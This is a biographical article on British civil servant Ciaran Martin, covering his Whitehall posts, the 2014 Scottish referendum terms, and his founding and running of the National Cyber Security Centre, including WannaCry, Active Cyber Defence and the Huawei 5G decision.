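# Ciaran Martin: from Whitehall and GCHQ to founding the National Cyber Security Centre and Oxford

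## Civil service posts before cyber security, to 2013

Ciaran Martin (born 1974) is a former British civil servant who led the UK government's work on cyber security until 2020. In 2016 he became the first chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and he now teaches at Oxford. His career matters chiefly because the NCSC brought into the open work that GCHQ had mostly done in secret. His earlier career also matters because he negotiated, for the UK government, the terms of the Scottish independence referendum, which could have broken up the United Kingdom.

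### The departments and their officials

Martin spent most of his career in the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and GCHQ. The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, designs taxes, runs economic policy and controls what other departments may spend. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and cabinet and coordinates policy across government. It also runs the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers meet in a crisis (Cabinet Office, 2023). GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.

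Permanent officials staff all three and keep their jobs when the government changes. Ministers decide policy and answer for it to Parliament. An official may advise, warn that a plan is unlawful, draft the text and negotiate within limits ministers set, but may not choose the policy or campaign for a party. Biographies of civil servants tend to obscure this division of roles, so that an official who "negotiated" or "spearheaded" a reform sounds like the person who decided on it.

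### Posts from the audit office to the constitution

Martin comes from Omagh in County Tyrone, according to The Irish Times' *Expert warns Boris Johnson over Scottish independence referendum refusal*, and earned a first-class degree in history at Hertford College, Oxford, in 1996. The government's official biography, *Ciaran Martin*, lists three years at the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, and then six at the Treasury. His present employer, the Blavatnik School of Government, dates his private secretary posts to 2002–2008. He worked first for the Treasury's permanent secretary, its most senior official. From 2005 he was principal private secretary to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's top civil servant.

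A private secretary runs a senior person's office, decides which papers they see and sits in on their meetings. The post carries little authority of its own, but its holder can watch closely how other people use theirs. Sir Gus O'Donnell moved from the Treasury job to the Cabinet Secretary's in 2005, so Martin seems to have followed him. On a flight home from New Zealand in 2007, not long before Martin began improvising constitutional rules himself, O'Donnell thought up a manual for handling a hung parliament. Martin (2021) recalls this in *Resist, Reform or Re-run?*, a paper on Scottish referendums, and adds that journalists later wrote about the manual as if it were ancient law.

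Martin was director of security and intelligence at the Cabinet Office from 2008 to 2011. In July 2011 O'Donnell brought him in as Constitution Director, a post he held until he moved to GCHQ.

The sources disagree on some details. The author's note in Martin's paper gives January 2014 as the date he left the constitution post, but Martin told MPs, in the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Intergovernmental relations* (2023), that his main work on devolution ended in late 2013. The official biography lists his title as "Executive Director, Constitution Group". It also places his Scottish negotiations before his appointment in 2011, which cannot be right, since the two governments reached their agreement in October 2012. A profile by the Blavatnik School of Government adds "National" to his security title.

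### Secret evidence in civil courts

While Martin held the security post, former detainees of the "war on terror" sued the British state. Common Dreams (2009) reported in October 2009 that seven men were suing the domestic and foreign intelligence services, MI5 and MI6, as well as the attorney general, the Home Office and the Foreign Office. They alleged complicity in torture, unlawful detention and rendition (the transfer of prisoners between countries without legal process). In its court papers, the government conceded that security service officers had repeatedly interviewed one Briton, Martin Mubanga, while plastic cuffs restrained his legs, and that the British services had supplied questions for others to put to detainees. Further papers, described in the BBC's *Downing Street's intervention in Guantanamo case*, showed that Downing Street had overruled the Foreign Office on how to handle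 Mubanga.

In an ordinary civil claim, each side sees whatever evidence the judge will use. The agencies could not defend themselves under that rule without exposing sources, some of them foreign. The Independent's *MI5 officers told to get on with the job in face of storm* reported that, according to MI5 and MI6, earlier court-ordered disclosures had already done harm, as foreign services had warned that they might stop sharing information.

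The government had a few options, each with drawbacks. It could claim public interest immunity, under which a judge may exclude a sensitive document from the case. That protects the secret, but neither side can then rely on the document, and an agency whose defence depends on the excluded papers may lose. It could pay to settle the claim. Or it could ask for a closed material procedure, in which the judge reads the secret evidence but the claimant and their lawyers do not. A special advocate, a security-cleared barrister, argues for the claimant in the closed part but generally may not discuss the secret material with them. Special advocates were already working in related litigation, including the High Court case *Binyam Mohamed v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2009).

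Ministers asked for the closed procedure. According to Global Policy Forum, the detainees' lawyers said extending it to a damages claim would set a dangerous precedent. The Court of Appeal refused the request in May 2010, and the government settled that November without admitting liability. In July 2011 the Supreme Court held that only Parliament, not judges, could create such a procedure for an ordinary damages trial. The government published a consultation paper that October, and Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act in 2013. The Act allows closed hearings in civil cases where disclosure would damage national security and a closed hearing serves the fair and effective administration of justice.

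Opponents object that nobody can answer evidence they have not seen. The claimant may know that a date is wrong or that an informer had a grudge, but the special advocate cannot ask. The agency accused of wrongdoing also chooses much of what the judge reads. Lord Neuberger, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, had given some support to that concern in the Mohamed case. The National reported his finding that MI5 had a "dubious record" there, and Amnesty International UK quoted his remark that the Foreign Office and MI5 had "an interest in the suppression of such information". Supporters of the Act could point out that a settlement leaves the public with no finding at all, though a finding reached after hearing one side's secret evidence is worth less than an ordinary one.

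There is little evidence of Martin's own involvement. According to the Blavatnik School's profile, part of his role was developing ways to put very sensitive evidence safely before a court, but the profile names no law. He had moved to the constitution post three months before the consultation paper appeared and was still there when the Act passed. It is reasonable to infer that he worked on the options, but the record does not support crediting him with the Act.

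### The royal succession

The constitution post also included a smaller task, changing the rules of royal succession. Under the old rule, a younger son of the monarch went ahead of his elder sister in line to the throne. The leaders of the sixteen countries that then shared the monarch agreed to end this in Perth, Australia, in October 2011. The UK's Succession to the Crown Act 2013 ended it for anyone born after 28 October 2011 and let heirs marry Catholics without losing their place. The Act took effect in March 2015, once the other countries had completed their own steps. The Blavatnik School of Government, Martin's employer, describes him as "spearheading" the change. As Constitution Director he may well have led the official work, but the decision belonged to the sixteen governments and their parliaments.

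### The terms of the 2014 referendum

A much larger task, the proposed referendum on Scottish independence, was already waiting when Martin arrived. In May 2011 the Scottish National Party (SNP) had won an outright majority in the Scottish Parliament, under an electoral system designed to prevent one, with a manifesto that promised a referendum. David Cameron, the prime minister, said on the morning of the result that he would not block it. Nobody in Whitehall had established whether the Scottish Parliament could lawfully hold such a vote, and Martin recalls finding no paper on file about it.

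The doubt came from the wording of the Scotland Act 1998, which reserves some subjects, including the Union, to Westminster and devolves the rest. A bill exceeds the Scottish Parliament's powers if it "relates to" a reserved subject. Jim Gallagher, a former director-general for devolution, told the Scottish Affairs Committee that this means "is mainly about". A bill to dissolve the Union would plainly fail that test, but it was less clear whether a bill to ask voters for their opinion would, because referendums in Britain do not bind the UK Parliament. Softer wording, such as a mandate to open negotiations, might have survived a challenge.

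In early autumn 2011 the government's law officers advised that the power belonged to Westminster, but ministers were nervous of saying so in public. Martin had by then begun talks with his Scottish counterpart, Ken Thomson. He had to conduct them without stating his own side's legal position, and Cameron's promise meant he could not threaten refusal. While the UK government stayed silent on the law, the Scottish Government spoke as though the process were its own to run. The UK government most feared a court case in which its lawyers would have to argue that Scots had no legal right to decide their future after voting to do so.

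Ministers briefly considered holding the vote under Westminster legislation, which nobody could have challenged in court, but decided that the legislation had to be made in Scotland. In January 2012 they published their legal view and offered to use section 30 of the Scotland Act, which lets the two parliaments adjust the boundary between their powers by an order that both approve, without a new Act. Its drafters had intended it for small corrections, such as which class of road Edinburgh should control, but the text also allowed its use for a vote on independence. The Scottish Government soon accepted the offer.

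The two governments then negotiated over the ballot paper and the rules. London wanted a single question, in or out. Edinburgh wanted the option of adding a third choice, greater devolution, but gave it up. In return, London dropped its demand that the order bind the Scottish Parliament to UK electoral law, and this also allowed 16- and 17-year-olds to vote. Martin thinks London gave up almost nothing by dropping the demand, since Edinburgh had already promised to follow UK practice on everything except the voting age. Edinburgh also got its way on timing. Alex Salmond, the first minister, kept saying that the vote would be held in the second half of 2014, and London did not object.

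The first draft of the order set the new power to expire on 31 December 2014. Near-final drafts were less clear, and on one reading they would have let the Scottish Parliament keep the power permanently and hold a second vote at any time. A small group of officials, including Martin, noticed this just before ministers met to approve the deal. Cameron insisted on a single vote within a fixed time, and his coalition partners agreed. Martin took the new wording to Thomson, fearing that such a late change would wreck the deal, but the Scottish side accepted at once. In Martin's view, they had no choice, because arguing for a permanent power would have shown that they expected to lose.

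Cameron, Salmond and their colleagues Michael Moore and Nicola Sturgeon met in Edinburgh on 15 October 2012 to conclude the Edinburgh Agreement. Martin and Thomson sat at the table but did not sign. Martin was the lead official on the UK side and helped to catch an error that could have changed the outcome, but ministers made the decisions at each point. He has credited Lord Wallace, a law officer in the coalition, with taking control of the legal question.

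Most of this account comes from Martin himself, who wrote it nine years later in support of repeating the process. Gallagher, who has disagreed with him on other points, told the same committee hearing that Martin and his colleagues "did a good job". Gallagher also thought two years was too long for a campaign and said that nobody had planned for what would follow. Martin agreed about the length and called the failure to work out the law before 2011 "a mistake of statecraft". He added that the UK government could have written a period of 20 or 25 years into the Agreement if it had really meant the vote to settle things for a generation.

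After the deal he became deputy chair of the committee overseeing the Scotland Analysis Programme, the UK government's series of papers on the consequences of independence, and was the main author of the first paper. Civil servants in Edinburgh, who belonged to the same civil service, were making the opposite case for Scottish ministers. He told MPs that Spanish officials found this hard to believe. He has since criticised part of the programme, writing that London should not have treated Scotland's expulsion from the European Union as near-certain when no one knew what would happen. Scotland voted to stay in the UK in September 2014, by 55% to 45%.

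### *Resist, Reform or Re-run?*

In April 2021, a month before a Scottish election, Martin published a paper on the lack of a rule for holding another independence referendum. He argued that if Scots again elected a majority committed to a referendum, the UK government could resist it, reform the UK as an alternative, or hold another vote as in 2014. He accepted that resistance would be lawful, since the UK Parliament could legislate to block any route the Scottish government found, but objected that it would change the basis of the union from consent to law. British leaders had long told Scots that they were free to leave; Margaret Thatcher wrote that "no English party or politician would stand in the way".

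Martin thought reform would fail because a federal system has to guarantee Scotland powers that Westminster cannot take back, and under parliamentary sovereignty no Parliament can bind the next. English voters who had just left the European Union to recover that sovereignty were unlikely to give it up for Scotland. The remaining option was another referendum on the 2014 terms. If Scotland voted No again, he wanted Parliament to set conditions for any third vote, such as a minimum gap or a higher threshold in the Scottish Parliament.

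UnHerd published a direct reply before the election. Its author pointed out that the 1707 treaty joined the two countries "for ever after" and contained no way out, and that Germany, Spain and the United States restrict or forbid secession. The author also argued that sharing money across a state becomes hard to justify if one part can leave whenever it is due to pay. The treaty wording does little to weaken Martin's case, which rests on what British governments said and did in the twentieth century, and he had already conceded the law and cited Spain himself. The argument about sharing is harder to answer. Martin's position is also somewhat inconsistent, since he suggests that a simple majority of Scottish members is arguably too low a bar for a third referendum but insists that it must suffice for a second, because Parliament should not change the rules after people have voted under them.

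Other analysts shared part of his view. Paun, Sargeant and Shuttleworth, writing for the London think tank Institute for Government in *A second independence referendum*, argued that the prime minister had the legal right to refuse a vote but might find continued pro-independence majorities all but impossible to resist. The 2021 election produced a pro-independence majority, but Boris Johnson refused a vote, and resistance has lasted longer than the paper suggested. By August, Wilson (2021) reported in *Union ‘will have to be tested again’ with another referendum*, Martin was predicting a stalemate. He also told The Herald that the Scottish Government would probably lose in court, and in November 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against it.

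The question was open again in 2026. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told First Minister John Swinney that independence was "off limits" (Morning Star, *‘Independence is off limits,’ Burnham tells Swinney*, 2026). *When IndyRef2 is a question of law* (McWilliam, 2026) examines a later Commons exchange in which an SNP member asked Burnham why Northern Ireland has a statutory route to a vote on leaving the UK and Scotland has none. Burnham answered that a call for a vote has to be considered once public opinion has changed, and that it was "exactly the same situation in Scotland". Swinney wrote to him asking to turn that principle into a legal mechanism (Scottish Government, *FM writes to PM on Scotland’s right to decide*, 2026).

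## Making the case for a National Cyber Security Centre, 2013–2016

According to Banerjee's *NCSC chief executive Ciaran Martin to leave post* (2020), Martin joined GCHQ's board in December 2013 and took charge of cyber security. Six months earlier, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for GCHQ's American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), had begun leaking documents about the two agencies' mass surveillance. Martin, who was not a technologist, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Q&A* that this crisis brought him to GCHQ, which wanted people who understood policy and communications. He told the Blavatnik School of Government that he found "only a tiny press office", which was used to dealing with local papers and was suddenly getting calls from The New York Times and Der Spiegel.

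### Who did what before 2016

About 15 departments, agencies and police bodies thought they had a key role in cyber security, writes Hannigan (2019), in *Organising a Government for Cyber*, a first-hand account by the man who directed GCHQ from 2014 to 2017. Very few of the people giving advice had deep technical skills, and nobody was sure which body would handle a given attack. These were the main ones:

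| Body | Where it sat | What it did | In 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESG (Communications-Electronics Security Group) | GCHQ | Advised departments on encryption and on protecting their networks | Joined the NCSC |
| Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure | MI5 | Advised key industries, mostly on terrorism; a small team covered cyber attacks | Cyber team joined |
| Centre for Cyber Assessment | GCHQ | Judged for ministers how serious a cyber threat was | Joined |
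| CERT-UK (Computer Emergency Response Team) | Cabinet Office | Coordinated the response to incidents from 2014 and ran a scheme for companies to share warnings | Joined |
| Office for Cyber Security and Information Assurance | Cabinet Office | Made policy and oversaw the national programme's money | Stayed separate |
| National Crime Agency | Law enforcement | Investigated cyber crime | Stayed separate, with close links |

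Martin was now responsible for CESG, the largest pool of expertise. It could advise departments but had little power to make them act, and its government customers had mixed opinions of it. Many GCHQ staff saw a posting there as a step down from intelligence work. Hannigan credits Martin with "huge strides" in making CESG's service consistent, though Hannigan was his boss and had promoted him.

### Why the voluntary approach stalled

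In January 2021, Martin told Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that for the first fifteen years of the century, governments had assumed the market would take care of most of the cyber security problem and the state need only deal with the most dangerous attackers (*One-off session with former chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2021). He said they had underestimated the effects of an internet that had put free connection ahead of security as it grew. He cited the American industrialist Art Coviello, who had looked back at four US strategies, two under George W. Bush and two under Barack Obama. All four encouraged companies to share information and work with the government, and Martin said they "had not really worked".

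Hannigan gave an example of why the market did so little. A cheap security camera that criminals have hijacked will probably still work as a camera, so its owner has nothing to complain about and its maker has no reason to pay for a repair. The harm falls on whoever the criminals use it to attack. Sharing information also had limits. GCHQ's experts doubted the value of pooling huge numbers of overlapping warnings unless someone could act on them. Surveys showed that companies had improved and then stopped improving.

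Martin had already said much the same in September 2016 at the Billington Cyber Security Summit, in a speech transcribed under the title *Ciaran Martin*. He argued that most attacks were unsophisticated and preventable, yet 65% of large British companies had reported a breach in the previous year. Investigators came to believe that the attacker in one breach of a British telecoms company had used SQL injection, a 1990s technique that involves typing database commands into a web form, although early speculation had centred on a highly skilled intruder.

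He was a little hard on his predecessors, however. The coalition government had set aside £650 million for cyber security in 2010, despite deep cuts elsewhere, and nearly 60% of it went to GCHQ. Some of that money paid for early trials of active defence with telecoms companies. The tax authority had also tried a service that warned it when it was dealing with known bad internet addresses. The service saved £40 million in fraud for £1 million spent, according to Osborne (2015) in *Chancellor's speech to GCHQ on cyber security*. The new strategy proposed extending such experiments to the whole country.

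### The activist strategy

Martin calls the alternative "activist", and he described four parts of it to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy.

The first was to take charge of serious incidents: detect them, decide who leads and tell the public plainly what to do.

The second was to work out which systems the country could least afford to lose and protect those. Martin opposed a fixed list of critical companies, since officials would get it wrong and events would make it outdated. In 2020, for instance, food distribution and small vaccine laboratories suddenly became critical. His staff could influence the design of new government systems. They helped plan Universal Credit, the single online system for working-age benefits, so that a fraudster who found one trick could not automate it across thousands of claims.

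Third, the government would repair defects in the internet itself that no company had a commercial reason to fix for everyone. The simplest case is email, whose original design lets a sender claim almost any address, so criminals could write to taxpayers as if from the tax office. A standard called DMARC lets the owner of an address tell receiving mail systems what to do with messages that fail a check on their origin. The government would try DMARC on its own addresses first, then press others to adopt it.

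The last part was to make technology easier for people to use safely "rather than shouting at them for getting it wrong all the time". If an internet provider blocks sites known to carry malicious software, a customer who clicks on a bad link usually comes to no harm. Such filtering looks like censorship, so Martin promised that private companies would run it and that customers could opt out. He also said in the Billington speech that the government should take the lead "at least temporarily", a qualification that later accounts of the strategy tend to omit.

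### Designing the centre

Many departments wanted to keep the existing bodies and house them together under a coordinator, as Australia did at the time, because each department would have kept control of its own area. Ministers saw that as a drawback. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, had complained to Hannigan and to the chancellor, George Osborne, that industry was getting advice from too many places. Andrew Parker, the head of MI5, overcame this resistance by giving up his own cyber staff to the new centre. The police stayed out because British police and prosecutors work independently of government direction. The centre did not take responsibility for the country's cyber skills either; Martin thought that reforming digital education for 66 million people while fixing cyber security was too much for one organisation.

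The argument for putting the centre inside GCHQ was that the experts and the secret data were already there. David Cameron told Hannigan that when officials met about an incident, most of the questions went to GCHQ, whoever else attended. Foreign intelligence agencies would also share secrets with GCHQ more readily than with a new civil service body. But departments disliked handing control to an intelligence agency, and some people feared that companies would not confide in GCHQ after the Snowden leaks. GCHQ staff also worried about what public work would do to their careers. Hannigan writes that industry was "universally in favour" of a solution based on expertise, but he cites no survey and had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

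Ministers and officials also had to decide whether the centre should be able to give orders. A company that has just suffered a breach will speak more freely to an adviser than to a body that can fine it. Martin saw some evidence of this in 2018, when the EU's data protection regulation, which carries heavy fines, came into force and companies began to bring their lawyers to what had been informal conversations. He also thought that a technical body could never judge what a bank or a telecoms company could afford. So the centre became an adviser, and regulators for each industry kept the power to enforce.

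The weakness of this choice is that companies can ignore advice, which was Martin's own complaint about the earlier strategies. By 2019 Hannigan thought the UK had been "too slow to use regulatory levers and too reliant on exhortation". Telecoms companies eventually told the government that they were reaching the limit of what they could do voluntarily, and ministers brought in a bill to regulate their security. Martin supported the bill, with the centre supplying technical advice and Ofcom, the communications regulator, applying it.

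The centre also had to work in public so that people could read its advice. In IASME's *Interview with Ciaran Martin, former CEO of the National Cyber Security Centre* (2020), Martin called "building an open subset of a secret organisation" the hardest part of the job. Publishing a warning can reveal to an attacker what GCHQ has seen. Even so, the centre published its technical reasoning for outsiders to criticise and borrowed staff from companies, many of whom had no security clearance.

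Osborne wanted the centre's headquarters to feel unlike a government department, and it took space in Nova South, a new commercial building in Victoria, near Westminster. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later called the selection process "unacceptable", according to the BBC's *GCHQ put 'image before cost' with new building*. Osborne had overruled very strong advice from the national security adviser, and GCHQ had to find almost £3 million a year from its own budget to cover the shortfall. The UK Government's reply, *Intelligence and Security Committee Report 'GCHQ Accommodation Procurement'* (2021), restated the need for "a coherent lead authority". That need is a good reason to have a centre, and openness is a good reason to put it somewhere visitors can enter, but neither required this particular building.

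### The conflict between attack and defence

GCHQ also breaks into computers abroad, using flaws in software. It can use a flaw only until the software's maker repairs it, but the same software often runs in British hospitals, banks and homes. Each time GCHQ finds a flaw, it can tell the maker, which protects everybody, or keep quiet, which leaves British users exposed to anyone else who discovers it. Critics therefore doubted that the public should take security advice from such an agency. In *Britain launches cyber security centre, but fails to protect citizens*, an article on the partisan site The Canary, Coburg (2017) complained that the centre offered no advice on protection from "the biggest hackers of all", meaning GCHQ and the NSA.

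Martin answered the general objection in the Billington speech. He said the government had made a "deliberate choice" to put the centre inside GCHQ because the centre's advice would be useful only if it drew on GCHQ's intelligence work. He added that Apple and other companies had publicly credited his organisation with finding 20 major flaws so far that year. The first point is serious, since an outside body would have known less about the most capable attackers. The second proves little because he did not say how many flaws GCHQ had found and kept secret.

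He conceded more after leaving office, telling the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that offensive operations depend on weaknesses in technology and that some of the tools Britain's allies built for these operations had leaked. He asked for "an unambiguous commitment to safer technology". Moving the centre out of GCHQ would not have solved the problem, because GCHQ would have kept collecting flaws with fewer defenders involved. But a separate centre could have promised more credibly to report every flaw it found.

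### From recommendation to opening

Banerjee writes that Martin recommended the centre to ministers after the May 2015 general election. Hannigan places the first discussions slightly earlier, in 2014–15, and says "we" put the idea forward. On 17 November 2015 Osborne announced at GCHQ that a single centre would replace what he called an "alphabet soup of agencies" and report to GCHQ's director. The UK Government confirmed in its defence and security review that the centre would lead the response to cyber attacks.

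Martin was appointed chief executive in February 2016, although Hannigan says they had chosen him during 2015. In May the centre issued a prospectus, and Computer Weekly reported that Martin had invited companies to say what they wanted from the centre. It began work on 3 October. A week later the Cabinet Office minister, Gummer (2016), told Parliament that CERT-UK had ceased operating and its staff had moved to the new centre. The Queen opened the headquarters in February 2017.

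Osborne's successor, Philip Hammond, launched the national strategy on 1 November 2016 with £1.9 billion over five years (UK Government, *Britain's cyber security bolstered by world-class strategy*, 2016). The previous programme had cost £860 million. Osborne put total government spending on cyber security, including the protection of its own networks, at more than £3.2 billion. The £1.9 billion covered more than the centre, including policing and training. The centre's own budget is hard to establish because part of the money comes from the account that funds the intelligence agencies. The centre had around 740 staff by early 2019.

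### Who deserves the credit

Sources credit different people for the National Cyber Security Centre. The University of Oxford's *Professor Ciaran Martin*, a biography from his employer, says that Martin "led a fundamental shift" in the UK's approach, and IASME, a certification company, calls the centre his idea. Robert Hannigan's own website says that Hannigan "led the creation" of the centre.

Before either Martin or Hannigan joined GCHQ, the first national cyber security strategy, commissioned by Gordon Brown as prime minister and published in 2009, had concluded that the UK needed central control. Martin turned that general aim into a recommendation and then built the organisation. Hannigan argued for the centre in the ministerial committee and took it into his agency, while Osborne made the decision and found the money. Matthew Gould ran the Cabinet Office's cyber team. Hannigan thinks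 it would have been difficult to put the centre inside GCHQ without the support of Mike Rogers, the NSA's director.

The most original technical work came from Ian Levy, a senior figure in CESG who became the centre's technical director. Martin and Hannigan asked him what he would do to make the country safer online if he could start from scratch. He soon returned with 12 measures, later grouped into seven, which became Active Cyber Defence, the programme of automated protections. Hannigan calls it "essentially the creation of one deep expert" and says that nobody had thought of it sooner because nobody had asked the right people. Martin has also shared the credit, thanking ministers and his technical, operational and communications staff.

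### The model abroad

According to the University of Oxford, Canada and Australia adopted the British model. Australia already had a cyber security centre when the NCSC opened, but it only housed several agencies together, the arrangement British departments had preferred. After a review in 2017, the Australian government put the whole centre under its signals intelligence agency in July 2018. Canada opened a centre that year, also inside its signals intelligence agency, with staff from three parts of government.

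The UK had also taken ideas from other countries. British officials had studied Israel and Singapore, and Hannigan admired Canada's defence of its government networks. Australia and Canada, which both followed the UK, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the UK, the United States and New Zealand, so they already trusted GCHQ and had similar agencies. The United States keeps its main civilian cyber defence agency outside the NSA, and European countries generally separate civilian cyber security from military and intelligence work.

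## Running the centre, 2016–2020

### WannaCry and the handling of incidents

The centre's first serious crisis was WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment). Martin told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that it was a North Korean attack "gone wrong", so badly configured that it spread through computers all over the world. Ministers had had a different kind of crisis in mind. When Philip Hammond launched the national strategy in late 2016, six months before WannaCry, he talked about attacks on power plants, because Russian hackers had recently cut off electricity in Ukraine.

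WannaCry used a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files within an organisation, so it could pass from one machine to the next without anyone clicking on a link. The method came from the NSA, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it that April. Critics of GCHQ's double role had worried about this danger, although in this case the leak came from an American agency.

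The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reconstructed the WannaCry attack on the English health service on Friday 12 May 2017. The first hospital trusts reported problems in the late morning. NHS England's emergency team heard at 1.06 pm and declared a major incident at 4 pm, but NHS England did not formally take the lead until 6.45 pm. Until then, staff rang NHS England, the health service's IT body NHS Digital, and the local police. Many trusts had lost their email or switched it off, so people shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. That evening a security researcher found a kill switch. WannaCry tried to contact a web domain before locking a machine, and it stopped locking machines once the researcher had registered that domain.

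By then the attack had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but still faced disruption, some because they had heard nothing from national bodies and shut down their own systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 GP practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at about 19,500. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. According to national bodies, no NHS organisation paid the ransom, and none reported harm to a patient. The health department later put the cost at £92 million.

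The attack spread through machines that lacked a patch Microsoft had issued in March. NHS Digital had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so old equipment was only a small part of the problem. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and failed every one, but it had no power to make them improve. The health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts followed its advice, and it had never rehearsed its cyber attack plan at local level.

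The NCSC worked with the National Crime Agency on the national response to WannaCry and published guidance, while the health service ran its own recovery. The centre was only seven months old and can hardly be blamed for unpatched hospital computers. A researcher outside government stopped the attack, so the NCSC can't take much credit for that. WannaCry showed the limits of a system in which local bodies are free to ignore good advice from national experts.

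In April 2018 the NCSC and the police adopted a common six-level scale for incidents. Category 1 is a national emergency, such as sustained disruption of essential services with severe economic consequences or loss of life, and ministers direct the response. The NCSC normally leads on categories 2 and 3, which cover serious harm to central government, essential services or large organisations. Officials put WannaCry in category 2. The NCSC shares category 4 with the police, who handle categories 5 and 6, covering attacks on small firms and individuals.

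Martin told the committee that intelligence officials take charge when a foreign state is responsible for an attack, whereas the police can lead if the culprits are criminals in the West. It may take weeks to find out which, and WannaCry looked like crime before investigators traced it to a state. Intelligence officials and police had learned in exercises to hand the lead back and forth. Martin valued this more than trying to predict the next attack, because in his experience the next crisis never resembled the last exercise. The centre also kept a technical panel on call day and night, so that a specialist checked any urgent advice before the public saw it.

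By early 2019 the centre had dealt with more than 1,100 incidents, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019). The NCSC believed that hostile states were behind most of them, directly or through criminal gangs, and it or its partners had detected about half. ITPro's *NCSC blocked over 600 cyber attacks against UK businesses in 2019* puts the figure in that year's annual review at more than 600. These numbers suggest a total somewhat above 2,000 for Martin's four years, so the "several thousand" in the Blavatnik School of Government's profile looks high. Martin thinks the counts show "nothing more than the capacity of the organisation". The centre picked the most important cases it had staff for, and one huge incident could take as much time as a hundred small ones.

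### Active Cyber Defence

Most attacks are cheap, repetitive frauds that never reach an incident team. Active Cyber Defence, the programme that grew out of Ian Levy's list, was supposed to stop them automatically and in bulk. One of its services, Protective DNS, works on the system that turns a website's name into the numerical address a computer needs. If someone in a government office clicks on a link to a known malicious site, the service blocks the address lookup and the page doesn't load. It also stops malicious software already on a network from contacting its owner for instructions. Another service, Mail Check, helps public bodies adopt DMARC and similar protections against forged email.

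Auditors found that the email work blocked 54.5 million fake emails in 2017–18. Criminals responded by sending from lookalike government addresses, so the centre built a tool against those as well. The tax authority, HMRC, had been one of the brands that fraudsters imitated most often worldwide, but it dropped out of the top 20. The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report for 2019 describes a matching rise in scams that imitated TV Licensing and the vehicle licensing agency, so some of the fraud had probably moved to those names.

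The best-known service is takedown, which means asking the companies that host malicious websites to remove them. Netcraft, a British security company, runs it for the NCSC. The company searches for sites that imitate trusted organisations or spread malicious software, notifies the host or owner, and tracks how long each site stays up. Martin told Parliament that the average life of such a site had fallen from more than a day to 45 minutes. He called this "a striking success" but added that quite a lot of the harm happens in the first hour.

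To see why that matters, suppose (with invented numbers) that a fake tax site catches 100 people if it stays up for 26 hours: 50 in the first hour, while the emails are fresh, and two in each hour after that.

| Site removed after | Cut in time online | People caught | Cut in people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hours | none | 100 | none |
| 11 hours | 58% | 70 | 30% |
| 45 minutes | 97% | about 38 | about 62% |

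Removing the site after 45 minutes eliminates nearly all of its time online but prevents less than two-thirds of the harm. If most victims click within ten minutes of the email's arrival, it prevents even less.

Martin warned the committee that his figures were probably a little out of date, and they don't match what the centre published. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC’s ‘Active Cyber Defence’ Initiative Boasts Impressive First-Year Results* reports a fall from 42 hours to 10 for sites that imitated government brands. Across all the sites in the service, the median time online was 9 hours in 2018 and 11 in 2019. Even the fastest quarter of fake government sites took up to 1.8 hours to come down in 2019. The mean doesn't match his figures either, because a few sites stay up for weeks and pull it above 200 hours. He may have been remembering a narrower group of sites.

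Removal also became slower in his last year. The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report for 2020 gives a median of 17 hours on the comparable measure, and 21 hours for fake government sites. Removal times depended heavily on the host. Microsoft and Amazon had typically removed fake government sites within an hour in 2019, but in mid-2020 the typical one at NameCheap, an American company, lasted more than 60 hours. By December NameCheap hosted over 60% of these sites. Total removals rose fifteenfold in 2020, to 700,595 campaigns, mostly because the service had started to target fake shops and false celebrity endorsements. Without these new categories, removals roughly doubled.

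Removal times improved after he left. The median for fake government sites was 14 hours in 2021, according to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 5th Year*. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) reports that more than half of phishing removals happen within an hour. That figure is the contractor's own, but if it is right, Martin's 45 minutes may now be close to true.

The UK's share of the world's phishing sites also fell, from 5.3% in 2016 to about 2% by 2019. This shows that Britain became a worse place to host phishing sites, but it is weaker evidence that British people became safer, since sites hosted abroad can be used to defraud them just as easily.

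### Huawei and the 5G network

Huawei, a Chinese company, had supplied British telecoms networks for more than 15 years when ministers had to decide whether it could help build 5G mobile networks. Since 2010 a centre in Oxfordshire, which Huawei paid for and GCHQ oversaw, had examined the company's products for flaws. Martin chaired the board that supervised this work. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering and said it could give only limited assurance that the UK could manage the risks in the long term.

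The NCSC nonetheless advised that a limited role for Huawei was manageable. It had to judge whether the equipment would give China, in Martin's words, "a button with which it could do harm", and whether the UK would come to depend on the company. Part of its reasoning was that telecoms security was poor whoever made the equipment. Martin later pointed to SolarWinds, a Texan software company that Russian hackers compromised to get inside American government departments and businesses. Russia sells the West very little technology, and the hackers did not need Russian-made equipment to get in. Excluding Huawei also carried a risk, because British operators would have only Nokia and Ericsson to choose from, and a serious flaw in either company's products would affect much more of the country.

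On 28 January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the network's core, which directs traffic and holds the most sensitive data, and to cap it at 35% of the outer part, mainly masts and antennas. The government set the cap so that the network could survive the failure or sabotage of Huawei's share.

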